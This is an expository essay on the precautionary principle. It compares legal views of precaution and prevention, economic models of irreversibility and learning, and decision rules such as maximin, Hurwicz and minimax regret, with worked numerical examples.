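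Suppose a government restricts a pesticide because early studies suggest that it is killing fish, and a year later a laboratory proves that it is. It would be absurd if the proof ended the government's duty to act, and it seems pointless to say that one duty has ended and another has begun. On Trouwborst's view, the same principle applies before and after the proof, so a separate principle of prevention is unnecessary.

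He finds support in the wording of several documents. In the Bergen declaration of 1990, one sentence requires environmental measures to "anticipate, prevent and attack" the causes of damage, and a later one deals with scientific doubt. An environmental law in Mozambique calls for avoiding serious damage whether or not there is scientific certainty. Many treaties mention precaution but not prevention, and their drafters surely did not mean states to guard against uncertain dangers while ignoring proven ones. Officials sometimes also use "precaution" to cover known dangers. After a fire at a chemical depot in the Dutch town of Drachten, the minister banned farmers from feeding local grass to their cows, citing only the precautionary principle, although the effects of several of the chemicals were known.

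Trouwborst argues convincingly that proof of harm cannot weaken a duty to act, but his reading of the documents is more doubtful. The Bergen sentence about preventing damage does not appear in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, and Sandin reads that principle as not requiring anyone to act, even when there is proof of harm. Treaty drafters may also have left out prevention because they took it for granted, or because other rules already dealt with known harms. Trouwborst distinguishes one such rule, the duty of states not to damage the environment of other states, from the principle of prevention.

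The European Union's treaties are the clearest example of the opposite approach. Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union says that environmental policy "shall be based on the precautionary principle" and on the principle "that preventive action should be taken". A lawyer would normally assume that each phrase was meant to add something. Trouwborst, discussing the same wording in the earlier EC Treaty, attributed it to a historical attachment to a theoretical distinction. He hoped that Europe would eventually drop the separate principle, but expected little change while the provision survived, as it has. Several other agreements, including the 1999 convention on the Rhine, also name both principles.

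The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* quotes a 2017 remark by the European Commission that precaution is more complex and dynamic than prevention, which deals with better-understood risks. The Commission added that a sharp line between them is hard to draw because science always involves some doubt. This supports Trouwborst's point about the boundary, but many distinctions are useful despite blurred boundaries, and some cases, such as TBT, are clear.

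Other scholars keep the two principles apart and treat prevention as the more basic one. Bandi (2023), in *Commentary on Strasbourg Principle no. 15*, calls prevention the "Golden Rule" of environmental law and precaution an additional guarantee with a "wider margin". Gervasi and Duvic Paoli, in *Harm to the Global Commons on Trial*, call prevention the "foundational norm" of international environmental law and argue that courts can use it in climate cases alongside the climate treaties. Part of their disagreement with Trouwborst may be about terminology. They think courts could use prevention in two forms, and one of these, a customary duty of due diligence, sounds close to the duty not to harm other states that Trouwborst sets aside.

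The legal status of precaution is a more serious difficulty for Trouwborst. He holds that it belongs to customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The legal scholar Ole Pedersen argues that both camps on this question misunderstand the precautionary principle and the nature of custom. If precaution turned out not to be customary law, lawyers who had already given up the principle of prevention would lack a separate basis for requiring states to stop known harms within their own borders. Even someone who accepts most of Trouwborst's reasoning therefore has a reason to keep both principles.

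His conclusion is limited to the environment. He thinks that the precautionary principle of general international law does not cover food safety, and he notes that when the appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled on the beef dispute in 1998, it was unwilling to give the principle much legal weight outside environmental law. A European official defending the hormone ban could not rely on the absorption argument, so she would still have to explain whether she was acting on proof or on suspicion.

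Even under a single principle, what governments should do would depend on whether a harm is proven or only suspected. In November 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney told the CIA to act on even a one per cent chance of "the unimaginable" as though it were a certainty. Trouwborst cites this as an example of precautionary reasoning in security policy. Cheney's instruction removes the difference between prevention and precaution by treating a small possibility as an established fact. Trouwborst's own principle would not allow this, because it requires the strictness of a measure to match both the likelihood and the gravity of the harm.

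### Managing a risk and managing a wait

Economists distinguish prevention from precaution by whether people expect to learn more. According to the OECD, the economists Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich see prevention as managing risk and precaution as managing the wait for better scientific information.

Prevention in economics means spending something in advance to make a loss less likely or less severe. *Prevention and precaution*, a survey by Courbage, Rey and Treich, gives as examples strong locks, which make a burglary less likely, and sprinklers, which limit the damage from a fire. In the simplest model, the buyer knows the probabilities. If locks reduce the chance of losing an amount *L* from *p* to *q*, and the buyer cares only about her average result, she should buy them whenever they cost less than (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

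Courbage and colleagues report a 1985 result by Dionne and Eeckhoudt that more risk-averse people always spend more on making a loss smaller, but do not always spend more on making it less likely. This is because prevention can fail. If a burglar breaks in despite a householder's locks, she loses her belongings and the price of the locks, which leaves her worse off than if she had never bought them. So even a very cautious person needs to know how well a safeguard works before she can tell whether it is worth having.

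Economists define precaution as involving at least two decisions, with a chance to learn in between. They do so because, in the standard theory of rational choice, which the statistician Leonard Savage developed, people act on their own estimates of probability. An estimate of 0.2 leads to the same choice whether it comes from decades of records (risk) or from a guess (uncertainty). The difference matters again if people expect to improve the guess later. Courbage and colleagues therefore describe precaution as a cautious, temporary decision that deals with a present lack of scientific evidence.

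Suppose a developer is considering a project that nobody can undo. It brings in 1 immediately and will later either gain 3 or lose 3, with equal probability. Starting now is worth 1 on average, because the later gain and loss cancel out. If she waits until she knows which it will be, she gives up the immediate 1 but starts only if the news is good, so waiting is worth half of 3, or 1.5. An irreversible project can therefore be worth postponing even if it looks profitable today, because starting it removes the option of acting on what people learn later. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

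### An example with a safeguard

The following example is the author's own and uses invented numbers. It adds a safeguard so that a regulator has to choose between prevention and precaution.

An activity yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. It may cause a harm of 100, and nobody can stop it once it has begun. The chance of harm is the same whichever period it begins in. A safeguard costs 6 and halves that chance, but engineers can install it only at the start. The regulator wants the best average result and values both periods equally. She can allow the activity now, require the safeguard now, or wait a period and then decide.

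Suppose first that she knows the chance of harm is 0.2. Without the safeguard, the activity earns 20 and causes an average loss of 20, so its net value is 0. The safeguard costs 6 and reduces the average loss to 10, which raises the net value to 4. If she waits, only one payment of 10 remains. Starting then would be worth −10 without the safeguard and −6 with it, so she would never allow the activity, and waiting is worth 0.

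Suppose instead that the chance is either 0 or 0.4, that she thinks these equally likely, and that a study will show next period which is right. Her average estimate is still 0.2, so both ways of starting now are worth the same as before, but waiting is worth more. If the study shows that the activity is harmless, she can allow it without the safeguard and gain 10. If the chance turns out to be 0.4, starting would be worth −30 without the safeguard and −16 with it, so she forbids the activity and gets 0. The average of these two outcomes is 5.

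| Choice | Chance known to be 0.2 | Chance is 0 or 0.4, and she will know next period |
|---|---|---|
| Start now without the safeguard | 20 − 20 = 0 | 20 − 20 = 0 |
| Start now with the safeguard | 20 − 6 − 10 = **4** | 20 − 6 − 10 = 4 |
| Wait | 0 | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = **5** |

The regulator's current estimate of the probability of harm is the same in both versions. Her best choice changes from a safeguard to a delay only because, in the second version, she expects to learn something in time to use it. In Gollier and Treich's terms, the safeguard is prevention and the delay is precaution.

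This result depends on whether the study gives an answer. Waiting is worth 5 multiplied by the chance of an answer next period, because without one she would still refuse to start. Waiting is therefore better than the safeguard only if she is more than 80 per cent confident that the study will succeed. A delay is hard to defend in this way if nobody is doing the research, as in the early years of BSE. *Reconstructing Precaution, Deconstructing Misconceptions* (2007) makes a related argument, that a reasonable precautionary principle should favour procedures that produce information over time.

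Irreversibility is just as important. If the safeguard would still be fully effective when engineers added it after the study, the regulator could allow the activity now and require the safeguard only if the chance turned out to be 0.4. That would be worth 20 − ½ × (6 + 20), or 7, which is better than waiting. If she could also stop the activity after one period and avoid all the harm, starting now would be worth 15, since she would collect 10 in the first period and another 10 if the study's result was good. A regulator who justifies a delay by the need for more knowledge should therefore be able to explain why she could not correct the mistake later.

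The economists' distinction gives an odd result for a danger whose probability nobody knows or ever expects to learn. De Sadeleer would treat measures against it as precautionary. On Gollier and Treich's account, they look more like prevention because no better information is expected, even though nobody has established the cause. The definition in the 2025 edition of the survey, *Prevention and Precaution* (Courbage, Peter and colleagues, 2025), fits such a case better. It describes precaution as a response to limited present information "which may become more complete over time", and "may" leaves open the possibility that it never will.

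### When the prospect of learning justifies less caution

In the example, expecting better information makes the regulator more cautious, but it does not always do so. Courbage and colleagues discuss a model of climate policy in which the economists Alistair and David Ulph found the opposite. Today's emissions add to a stock of gas that causes damage later, and people can adjust their later emissions once they know how serious the damage is. Under some assumptions, the prospect of better information leads them to emit more now, because they can cut back later if the damage turns out to be serious.

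Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) showed in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* that, in a model of this kind, expected scientific progress justifies earlier preventive effort only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Absolute risk aversion measures how much people dislike risk, and prudence measures how strongly a risky future makes them want to keep something in reserve. If *u* is the utility of consumption, absolute risk aversion is −*u*″/*u*′ and prudence is −*u*‴/*u*″.

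In one common family of utility functions, relative risk aversion is a constant γ. If consumption is *c*, absolute risk aversion is then γ/*c* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*c*, so prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion only when γ is less than 1. People with a γ above 1 would do less now if they expected better science later, even though they dislike risk more. A government therefore cannot defend early restrictions merely by saying that scientists will soon know more. It also has to consider how much damage is building up in the meantime and how easily people could respond to bad news.

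Some economists reject the idea that uncertainty is only a matter of expected learning. Godard's *On the Precautionary Principle* (2026) looks back at the French debate around 2000 and contrasts the model by Gollier and colleagues with a 2002 paper by Henry and Henry. Henry and Henry distinguished risk from ambiguity, where scientific uncertainty leaves the probabilities unclear, and argued that decision-makers would do worse if they set aside ambiguous risks and actions. Their account does not make precaution depend on waiting for information, so it is closer to de Sadeleer's.

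Godard also repeats a warning from his earlier work that the sooner people consider a possible hazard, the more severe it can seem and the stricter the action they take against it. A regulator who considers an additive before anyone has studied it may imagine many harms that later studies would rule out. A ban at that stage might reflect her lack of knowledge more than the additive's danger.

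## Pessimism: expecting the worst and choosing by the worst case

A regulator who imagines a dozen harms from an additive before anyone has studied it is being pessimistic, whatever she then does about it. Critics often object that precaution in general is pessimistic in this way. In *A Precautionary-Principled Approach Towards Uncertain Risks*, the psychologist Charles Vlek lists the "inherent pessimism" of the precautionary principle among the main subjects of controversy. According to *The Precautionary Principle in the Context of Mobile Phone and Base Station Radiofrequency Exposures*, UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science disagrees with the critics and regards the principle as a rational rule that does not rest on anxiety or emotion.

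"Pessimism" can describe either what people believe about the future or how they choose between options. Someone can be pessimistic in one way but not the other, and evidence that ought to change a pessimistic belief may be irrelevant to a pessimistic way of choosing.

### Pessimism as a kind of belief

Sandin treats pessimism as a matter of belief, whereas precaution is a matter of action. On his account, a pessimist is someone who, in relation to a certain norm, tends to do at least one of three things:

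1. assign low values to future states;
2. assign high probabilities to states that she values low;
3. assign low probabilities to states that she values highly.

Three officials might be pessimistic about growth hormones in beef for different reasons. The first thinks cheaper beef would hardly improve anyone's life, even if the hormones were safe. The second thinks the hormones will probably cause cancer. The third expects no illness but doubts that farmers will pass their savings on to shoppers. A convincing study showing that the hormones are harmless should change the second official's mind, but the other two could accept it and remain just as pessimistic.

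Whether pessimism is a mistake depends on the norm it is measured against, which Sandin leaves open. If the norm is what the evidence supports, a pessimist is wrong by definition. If it is what most officials expect, she may be right, and there is some historical evidence for her view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel found that governments have often responded too late to emerging threats, causing serious and lasting harm. He also examined cases that critics had called excessive precaution. In many of them governments had not regulated at all, and where they had, the rules were mostly mild and easy to reverse, such as an American warning label on products containing saccharin. This record is a good reason to expect governments to be slow, but a much weaker reason to expect any particular new substance to be dangerous.

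Sandin uses two pilots to show that optimists can take precautions. Harry and Sally, who fly their own planes, agree that a crash is extremely unlikely and that the consequences would not be very severe. Harry flies without a parachute, but Sally buys one. She has taken a precaution, although she is just as optimistic as he is. A pessimist who no longer cares what happens may expect the worst and do nothing to avoid it. Sandin accepts that pessimism and precaution usually go together in everyday life, because pessimists who act on their beliefs will typically take precautions.

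Extreme pessimism can prevent an action from being a precaution. If Sally were certain that her plane would crash, taking a parachute would not meet Sandin's uncertainty criterion, just as a parachutist's taking one does not.

Sandin does not explain why Sally and Harry act differently when they have the same beliefs. Sally may mind the price and weight of a parachute less than Harry does. Or she may choose by comparing the worst outcomes with and without one, however unlikely she thinks they are. Many people would call that way of choosing pessimistic, even though she is as optimistic as Harry about what will happen.

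### Giving bad forecasts more weight

Some philosophers have recommended pessimistic beliefs as a policy. The German philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristic of fear", which gives more weight to pessimistic forecasts than to optimistic ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this idea underlies one reading of the precautionary principle, on which evidence that an activity causes serious and irreversible harm should count for more than evidence that it is safe or beneficial. On the same evidence, officials might even assign such a harm a higher probability than they would a less alarming effect.

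Jonas's rule is attractive because wrongly believing a gloomy forecast is the less serious mistake. It means people lose a benefit that they might still get later, whereas if officials wrongly believe a cheerful forecast, people may lose something that nobody can replace.

The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm objected in 2002 that such a rule systematically discounts evidence pointing in one direction. They thought it would hold back science and, in the long run, distort people's beliefs about the world and do more harm than good.

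Suppose an official begins by thinking that an additive is as likely to be harmful as not. Each worrying study should double the odds of harm and each reassuring study should halve them, so after ten of each the odds should still be even. But if she counts every worrying study twice, she will end up with odds of 1,024 to 1 that the additive is harmful. After one study of each kind her odds would have been only 2 to 1, so more research has made her error much worse. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends precaution as a way of gaining time to learn, because double-counting keeps the official from learning that the additive may well be safe.

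### Preferring false alarms

A more moderate proposal concerns which kind of mistake officials should try hardest to avoid. Researchers who test whether a chemical causes an illness usually start from the null hypothesis that it does not. They make a false positive, or type I error, if they report a link that does not exist, and a false negative, or type II error, if they fail to report one that does. If they demand less evidence before reporting a link, they will miss fewer real links but report more false ones.

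Scientists usually guard most carefully against false alarms, because a false claim, once accepted, can mislead later research. The philosopher Stephen John argues that regulatory science needs a different standard. Martin Peterson, also a philosopher, goes further and argues that decision-makers, though not scientists, should try to acquire beliefs that are likely to protect human health, and that it matters less whether those beliefs are likely to be true.

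How far regulators should go depends on how good their tests are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 chemicals are harmful. A strict standard of evidence identifies 60 per cent of the harmful chemicals and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. A looser standard identifies 90 per cent of the harmful chemicals but wrongly flags 20 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Standard of evidence | Harmful chemicals found | Harmful chemicals missed | False alarms |
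|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 | 20 | 19 |
| Loose | 45 | 5 | 190 |

The looser standard finds 15 more harmful chemicals but raises 171 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if missing a harmful chemical is more than about 11 times as bad as restricting a harmless one. That may well be true of a chemical that causes brain damage in children, but probably not of one that causes a mild rash. Vlek argues more generally that no single amount of evidence is enough for every such judgment, and that catching more dangers brings more false alarms as the test gets weaker. If a test could not tell harmful chemicals from harmless ones at all, a looser standard would flag both kinds at the same rate.

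Regulators can also reject scientists' standard of proof without becoming biased in the other direction. *Taking action on developmental toxicity*, an article about substances that harm children's development, argues against minimizing false positives by default in health science. It favours a "preponderance of evidence" rule, under which regulators would treat a substance as harmful once the evidence made this more likely than not. This rule is pessimistic only compared with scientists' usual caution about announcing a discovery.

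A further question is whether a preference for false alarms should affect beliefs at all. Vlek considers an unattended suitcase on a crowded train between Amsterdam and The Hague. The authorities can stop all the trains on the line or let them run. He rates the four possible results from 0 to 100.

| | Suitcase is harmless | Suitcase is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Let the trains run | 100 | 0 |
| Stop the trains | 60 | 80 |

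If the chance of danger is 20 per cent, letting the trains run is worth 80 on average and stopping them is worth 64. Stopping becomes the better choice only when the chance is above one in three. Suppose somebody argues that an explosion would be far worse than these figures imply. Because 0 and 100 are the fixed ends of the scale, Vlek represents this by raising the two middle values, so that stopping the trains is worth 90 if the suitcase is harmless and 95 if it is dangerous. At a 20 per cent chance of danger, stopping is now worth 91 on average, while letting the trains run is still worth 80. Stopping is now the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above about 9.5 per cent.

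The authorities in this example accept more false alarms because they think a missed bomb would be worse, not because they think a bomb is more likely. They can do this and still estimate the danger as accurately as possible. If they also raised the estimate because a bomb would be so terrible, they would be counting its badness twice. An official who thought the chance was 5 per cent but called it 15 per cent to be on the safe side would stop the trains, although a 5 per cent chance does not justify that even under the values that treat a missed bomb as worse.

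Peterson preferred to adjust beliefs because he had argued that no version of the precautionary principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes (Elkin 2021, *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*). He thought the principle could still serve as a rule about what to believe. Besides a preference for false positives, his version includes an "ecumenical principle" that decision-makers should consider the views of all the experts, however obscure. They must believe what every expert believes, may believe what at least some experts believe, and must not believe what no expert believes.

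Peterson's rule does not reliably produce caution. If one toxicologist thinks an additive is dangerous and another thinks it is safe, the rule permits an official to believe either. Elkin objects that this lets the official ignore an expert she was supposed to consider. Averaging expert opinions is not much better. If two equally reliable doctors put the chance that a treatment works at 0.3 and 0.9, the average of 0.6 hides how far apart they are. Elkin proposes that the decision-maker keep both figures and treat her own opinion as imprecise. That is more honest about the disagreement, but it leaves her without a single probability to use when she chooses.

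### Acting on an assumption without believing it

Harris and Holm's objection is about beliefs, so regulators can avoid much of it by acting on pessimistic assumptions without believing them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these assumptions precautionary defaults. Regulators use them until they get the information they lack.

The standard example comes from toxicology, where regulators take a dose of a chemical that seems acceptable in animals and divide it by a safety factor, usually 100, to set an acceptable dose for people. If the acceptable dose in rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams. Regulators use the factor because they do not know how sensitive people are, and they need not think that people are 100 times as sensitive as rats. If good human data later show that a factor of 10 is enough, they can raise the limit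 without correcting any earlier scientific claim.

Defaults of this kind are also better than assuming the worst. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik criticizes popular versions of the precautionary principle under which regulators would assume the worst about anything uncertain. He imagines two new pesticides, each with only one preliminary study. The results suggest that pesticide A very probably causes cancer but show no sign that pesticide B does. Someone who assumes the worst has to treat both as serious carcinogens and put equal effort into controlling them. Tomasik thinks it would be more useful to say that the chance of causing cancer is perhaps 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B, even though these figures are inexact.

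A safety factor does not have this fault, because it makes every limit stricter but preserves the relative differences between chemicals. If animals tolerate 50 times as much of one chemical as of another, its limit for people will also be 50 times as high. The remaining danger is that officials forget why they adopted a default. After a factor of 100 has appeared in official tables for thirty years, they can easily mistake it for a finding about human biology.

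### The farmer's choice

Worst-case rules of choice can make people act as though they expected disaster, whatever they believe. The best known is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It does not use probabilities, and the chooser only has to rank the outcomes, without saying how much better one is than another.

This example uses the encyclopedia's payoffs but adds a farmer, who can plant a hardy crop or a richer one. The payoffs are in tonnes harvested.

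| | Good year | Drought |
|---|---|---|
| Hardy crop | 7 | 6 |
| Richer crop | 15 | 5 |

Under maximin, the farmer plants the hardy crop, because it yields 6 tonnes in a drought and the other crop yields 5. This looks too cautious, because the farmer gives up 8 tonnes in a good year to gain 1 tonne in a drought, and the choice would be the same even if droughts came once in a century.

A farmer who maximizes her average harvest would plant the hardy crop only if she were very pessimistic about the weather. If *p* is the chance of drought, the average harvests are:

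- hardy crop: 7(1 − *p*) + 6*p* = 7 − *p*
- richer crop: 15(1 − *p*) + 5*p* = 15 − 10*p*

The hardy crop is better when 7 − *p* is greater than 15 − 10*p*, that is, when *p* is greater than 8/9, or about 89 per cent.

A rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz takes account of both the worst and the best outcome of each option. The chooser gives a weight α, between 0 and 1, to an option's worst outcome and the remaining 1 − α to its best. The rule is the same as maximin when α = 1, and when α = 0 it becomes maximax, which selects the option with the best possible result. In the farmer's case the scores are 7 − α for the hardy crop and 15 − 10α for the richer one, so a Hurwicz chooser plants the hardy crop only if α is greater than 8/9.

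The arithmetic is the same as before, but α measures how much the farmer cares about bad results compared with good ones, whereas *p* is a probability about the weather. The farmer can be wrong about *p*, but no one can use rainfall records to show that α is mistaken.

Suppose three neighbours all plant the hardy crop. Anna maximizes her average harvest and thinks the chance of drought is 95 per cent. Ben uses Hurwicz's rule with α at 0.95 and has no view about the weather. Clara uses maximin. A meteorologist then proves that droughts come only one year in ten. Anna now expects an average of 6.9 tonnes from the hardy crop and 14 from the richer one, so she switches. Ben and Clara can accept the proof and keep planting the hardy crop, because their rules don't use probabilities. They would switch if the meteorologist proved that a drought was impossible, or that the richer crop did better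 in dry soil than they had thought.

Disputes about risky technologies often go wrong in this way. An engineer who spends years proving that a reactor is unlikely to fail may persuade people like Anna and then accuse people like Clara of ignoring evidence that they may fully understand. The engineer would do better to ask whether the odds should matter to Clara's choice, which is a question about values and rationality more than reactors.

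### Two defences of worst-case thinking

Vlek describes maximin as reflecting an "indiscriminate belief in bad luck". He adds that when people have no information about probabilities, they have no more logical reason to be pessimistic than optimistic. This would be a strong objection if maximin depended on such a belief, because a farmer's decisions do not make bad weather more likely.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two arguments for giving the worst case extra attention. In the first, based on ambiguity, people who cannot assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. In the second, based on an attitude to risk, worse outcomes deserve more attention even when people know the probabilities. The article argues that the second is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. If so, people can care most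 about the worst case without believing in bad luck, and Vlek's description does not apply to all of them.

The argument from ambiguity does leave some room for evidence. Elkin suggests a version of maximin for people whose experts give different probabilities. They calculate each option's average result using each expert's figure, then choose the option whose lowest average is highest. Suppose two meteorologists put the chance of drought at 30 and 95 per cent. The lowest average is 6.05 tonnes for the hardy crop and 5.5 for the richer one, so the farmer plants the hardy crop. If the second meteorologist lowers her estimate to 80 per cent, the lowest averages become 6.2 and 7, and the farmer switches. Evidence about the odds can therefore change the farmer's choice, but in this example only by changing the most pessimistic estimate the farmer takes seriously.

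### When maximin makes sense

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts that maximin is a poor rule in general but thinks it is reasonable in some circumstances. Drawing on John Rawls, he requires four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

1. The decision-makers cannot know the probabilities of the outcomes, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
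3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

The farmer's case fails at least the second condition if she has a good use for 8 more tonnes, and it fails the third if she could live on 5. But suppose her family needs 6 tonnes to survive the winter, has little use for more, and has no idea how often droughts come. The possible harvests are the same as before, but the richer crop could now lead to starvation, because 5 tonnes is too little to live on. The hardy crop carries no such risk, so it is sensible to follow maximin.

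Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. He thinks the four conditions also fit familiar cases for precaution, such as climate change. In his view, people in these cases disagree less about the rule than about whether its conditions hold, for instance about which outcomes are unacceptable. An advantage of his approach is that it gives the two sides something specific to argue about.

The second condition is the most demanding. Aldred takes it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain could outweigh them. Few people live by such a rule, since most accept a tiny risk of death when they drive to a restaurant. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves results about two plausible formulations of the principle as a rule of choice. The results illustrate how hard it is to reconcile the principle with accepting any trade-offs between catastrophic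 risks and more ordinary goods. Gardiner's conditions keep maximin out of most everyday decisions, but the problem remains where maximin does apply.

The fourth condition excludes far-fetched scenarios. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster says that a doom scenario must reach a minimum level of plausibility before governments take precautions against it. Other writers have called this an "anti-paranoia requirement" or a "de minimis requirement". Maximin needs such a filter more than other rules do. If someone chooses by expected value, she can give a far-fetched scenario a tiny probability, so that it has little effect on her choice in most cases, but if she uses maximin, every scenario she considers counts in full, however improbable it is.

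### The dying lake

Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, examined maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle. In his example, a lake is dying and scientists disagree about whether treating it with iron acetate would help. The death of the lake has a value of −12, and the treatment's harm to land animals has a value of −5. The example shows that two cautious rules can lead to opposite decisions.

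The alternative to maximin here is minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An outcome's regret is the difference between it and the best outcome the chooser could have had in the same scenario. The table gives each value with its regret in brackets.

| | Only treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst value | Largest regret |
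|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 (0) | −5 (5) | −17 (5) | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 (7) | 0 (0) | −12 (0) | **−12** | 7 |

The encyclopedia lists the value of a successful treatment as 5, but it should be −5, because its regret table shows a regret of 7 for doing nothing in that scenario, which is the difference between −5 and −12.

Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for treating the lake. Under minimax regret, treating the lake is better because its maximum regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson thinks maximin gives the more precautionary answer, because taking precautions means avoiding bad outcomes, especially the worst ones. The economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

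Both rules leave out how confident the scientists are in their opinions. Let *D* be the harm of the lake's death and *c* the harm of the treatment, with *D* greater than *c*.

- Maximin never recommends treatment. The worst case with treatment is a dead lake and harmed animals, and the worst case without it is only a dead lake.
- Minimax regret recommends treatment when *D* − *c* is greater than *c*, which means that the death of the lake must be more than twice as bad as the treatment.
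- An expected-value chooser recommends treatment when *q* × *D* is greater than *c*, where *q* is the probability that only the treatment will save the lake. With Hansson's numbers, *q* has to be above 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

Maximin therefore recommends what someone would choose if they were certain that the treatment is useless. Minimax regret recommends what someone maximizing expected value would choose if they thought there was an even chance that the lake needs the treatment and will respond to it. This fits Chisholm and Clarke's finding that minimax regret can recommend a measure of doubtful effectiveness if the damage it might prevent is large enough. Although the rule appears neutral about probabilities, it can favor the remedy, and would still recommend the treatment if only one scientist in twenty thought it would work.

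Hurwicz's rule does no better here. It favours doing nothing, whatever weight the chooser gives to the worst case, because doing nothing has both a better best outcome than treatment (0 against −5) and a better worst outcome (−12 against −17). The rule compares only the extremes, so the possibility that treatment would save the lake when nothing else would has no effect on the choice.

Hansson's conclusion that doing nothing is the precautionary choice is hard to accept without qualification. Maximin guarantees only that the result will be no worse than a dead lake, but Gardiner's approach requires that guaranteed minimum to be acceptable. Sandin's maxim about naming the outcome also applies, because adding iron acetate would be a precaution against the death of the lake, while leaving it out would be a precaution against poisoning the land animals.

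Hansson himself pointed out several limits of maximin. Precaution has to apply symmetrically, so officials must consider the worst case of both acting and not acting. If both look terrible, the rule may give little guidance. This is close to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's charge, quoted in *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology*, that the precautionary principle is "paralyzing". Officials must also be able to compare the outcomes to tell which is worst.

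The authorities also have to decide which scenarios are too remote to include, and Hansson thinks it is hard to draw that line in a principled way. Suppose someone suggests that an untreated lake might breed toxic algae that would poison every river downstream, at a value of −30. Assuming that iron acetate would stop the algae, maximin requires adding it if the authorities include this scenario, and doing nothing if they dismiss it. The decision then depends on a judgment about plausibility that maximin provides no way to make.

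Finally, Hansson warned that cautious decisions in individual cases may add up to an incautious result overall. For example, a doctor who is unsure whether a child's infection is bacterial may prescribe antibiotics to avoid the worst case for that child. If every doctor does the same, bacteria are more likely to become resistant and the drugs to stop working for everyone, which is worse than the outcome each doctor was trying to avoid.

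### What a gloomy forecast can justify

A pessimist who values every future state less than other people do, by the same amount, has no reason to choose differently from them. If a pessimistic farmer subtracts 3 from every figure in her table, the hardy crop is worth 4 or 3 and the richer crop 12 or 2. The hardy crop still has the better average only if the chance of drought is above 8/9, and maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule each pick the same crop as before. Pessimism affects a choice only when it lowers the prospects of one option more than those of another.

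The same is true of pessimism about probabilities. In Hansson's example, the most pessimistic scientists think the lake will die whatever anyone does. They have no reason to add iron acetate, because they think it would only harm the animals as well. The scientists who think the treatment would save the lake are more hopeful, and they have the best reason to use it. Anyone who uses a forecast of harm to argue for a rule therefore has to show that the rule would help, which is also part of Sandin's reasonableness criterion.

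The European official whose real reason for the beef ban is pessimism has to show this too. The ban might do no good if farmers responded by using more of some other drug. She may also have to be pessimistic about the government. Inspectors may be careless, smugglers may bring in banned hormones, and ministers may exempt their friends. To support a ban, she needs evidence for expecting more from the rule than from the food industry.

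A well-founded forecast of harm can still justify looking for remedies and funding research into which of them work, and Vlek thinks that precautionary pessimism should encourage better control of uncertain risks. But people can reach cautious conclusions without special pessimism. Tomasik, who wants decision-makers to use expected values, argues that they should be very cautious about novel and powerful technologies such as molecular nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule. People could use it for billions of years if it works, so delaying it would sacrifice little of the benefit, while the harm could last indefinitely if it goes wrong.

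Even so, he does not think that cautious developers should slow down as much as possible, because less scrupulous ones might overtake them before safety measures were ready. He would rather have developers coordinate, with technological controls modelled on arms control. The same gloomy forecast may lie behind a slowdown by one laboratory or one agreed by all of them, but only the agreement would deal with the danger that someone else gets there first.

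## How writers classify precautionary principles and measures

Several different kinds of rule have served as versions of the precautionary principle. Maximin guides choices, a preference for false alarms over missed dangers affects beliefs, and Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration only rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for delay. Scholars have sorted such principles, and the measures that governments take under them, in at least five ways.

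An invented case makes the schemes easier to compare. A preservative keeps dangerous bacteria out of sausages. Two studies found liver tumours in rats that ate it, another found none, and nobody knows whether it harms people. A food agency proposes to ban the preservative unless its manufacturer shows that it poses no appreciable risk.

### What a principle is for

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts principles by function, drawing on work by Sandin, Steel and the philosopher Christian Munthe:

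- Action-guiding principles concern which option people should choose in given circumstances.
- Epistemic principles concern what they should believe, or at least assume, under uncertainty.
- Procedural principles concern how they should reach a decision.

The agency could reach its ban by any of these routes. It might follow the action-guiding rule "ban any additive that plausibly causes a serious illness". It might adopt the epistemic rule "treat an additive as a carcinogen if two animal studies point that way", then apply an ordinary food law against carcinogens. Or it might follow a procedural rule that puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, and ban the preservative because the company cannot meet that burden. The scheme therefore classifies the agency's reasoning more than the ban, and critics need to know which route the agency took. Someone who thinks two animal studies are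 weak evidence can attack the epistemic rule, but that objection has less force against the procedural rule because the company has to supply the evidence.

The procedural group is the most mixed. It includes Peterson's "transformative decision rule", which turns one decision problem into another. Officials rule out any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed level, *c*, then use another rule to choose among the options that remain. Suppose the agency sets *c* at 1,000 deaths. It can't allow the preservative, because there is some chance that more than 1,000 people would die of cancer. It can't ban the preservative either, because there is some chance that sausages without it would fatally poison more than 1,000 people. The rule helps only if at least one option carries no chance of an outcome worse than *c*, or if officials may ignore very small chances.

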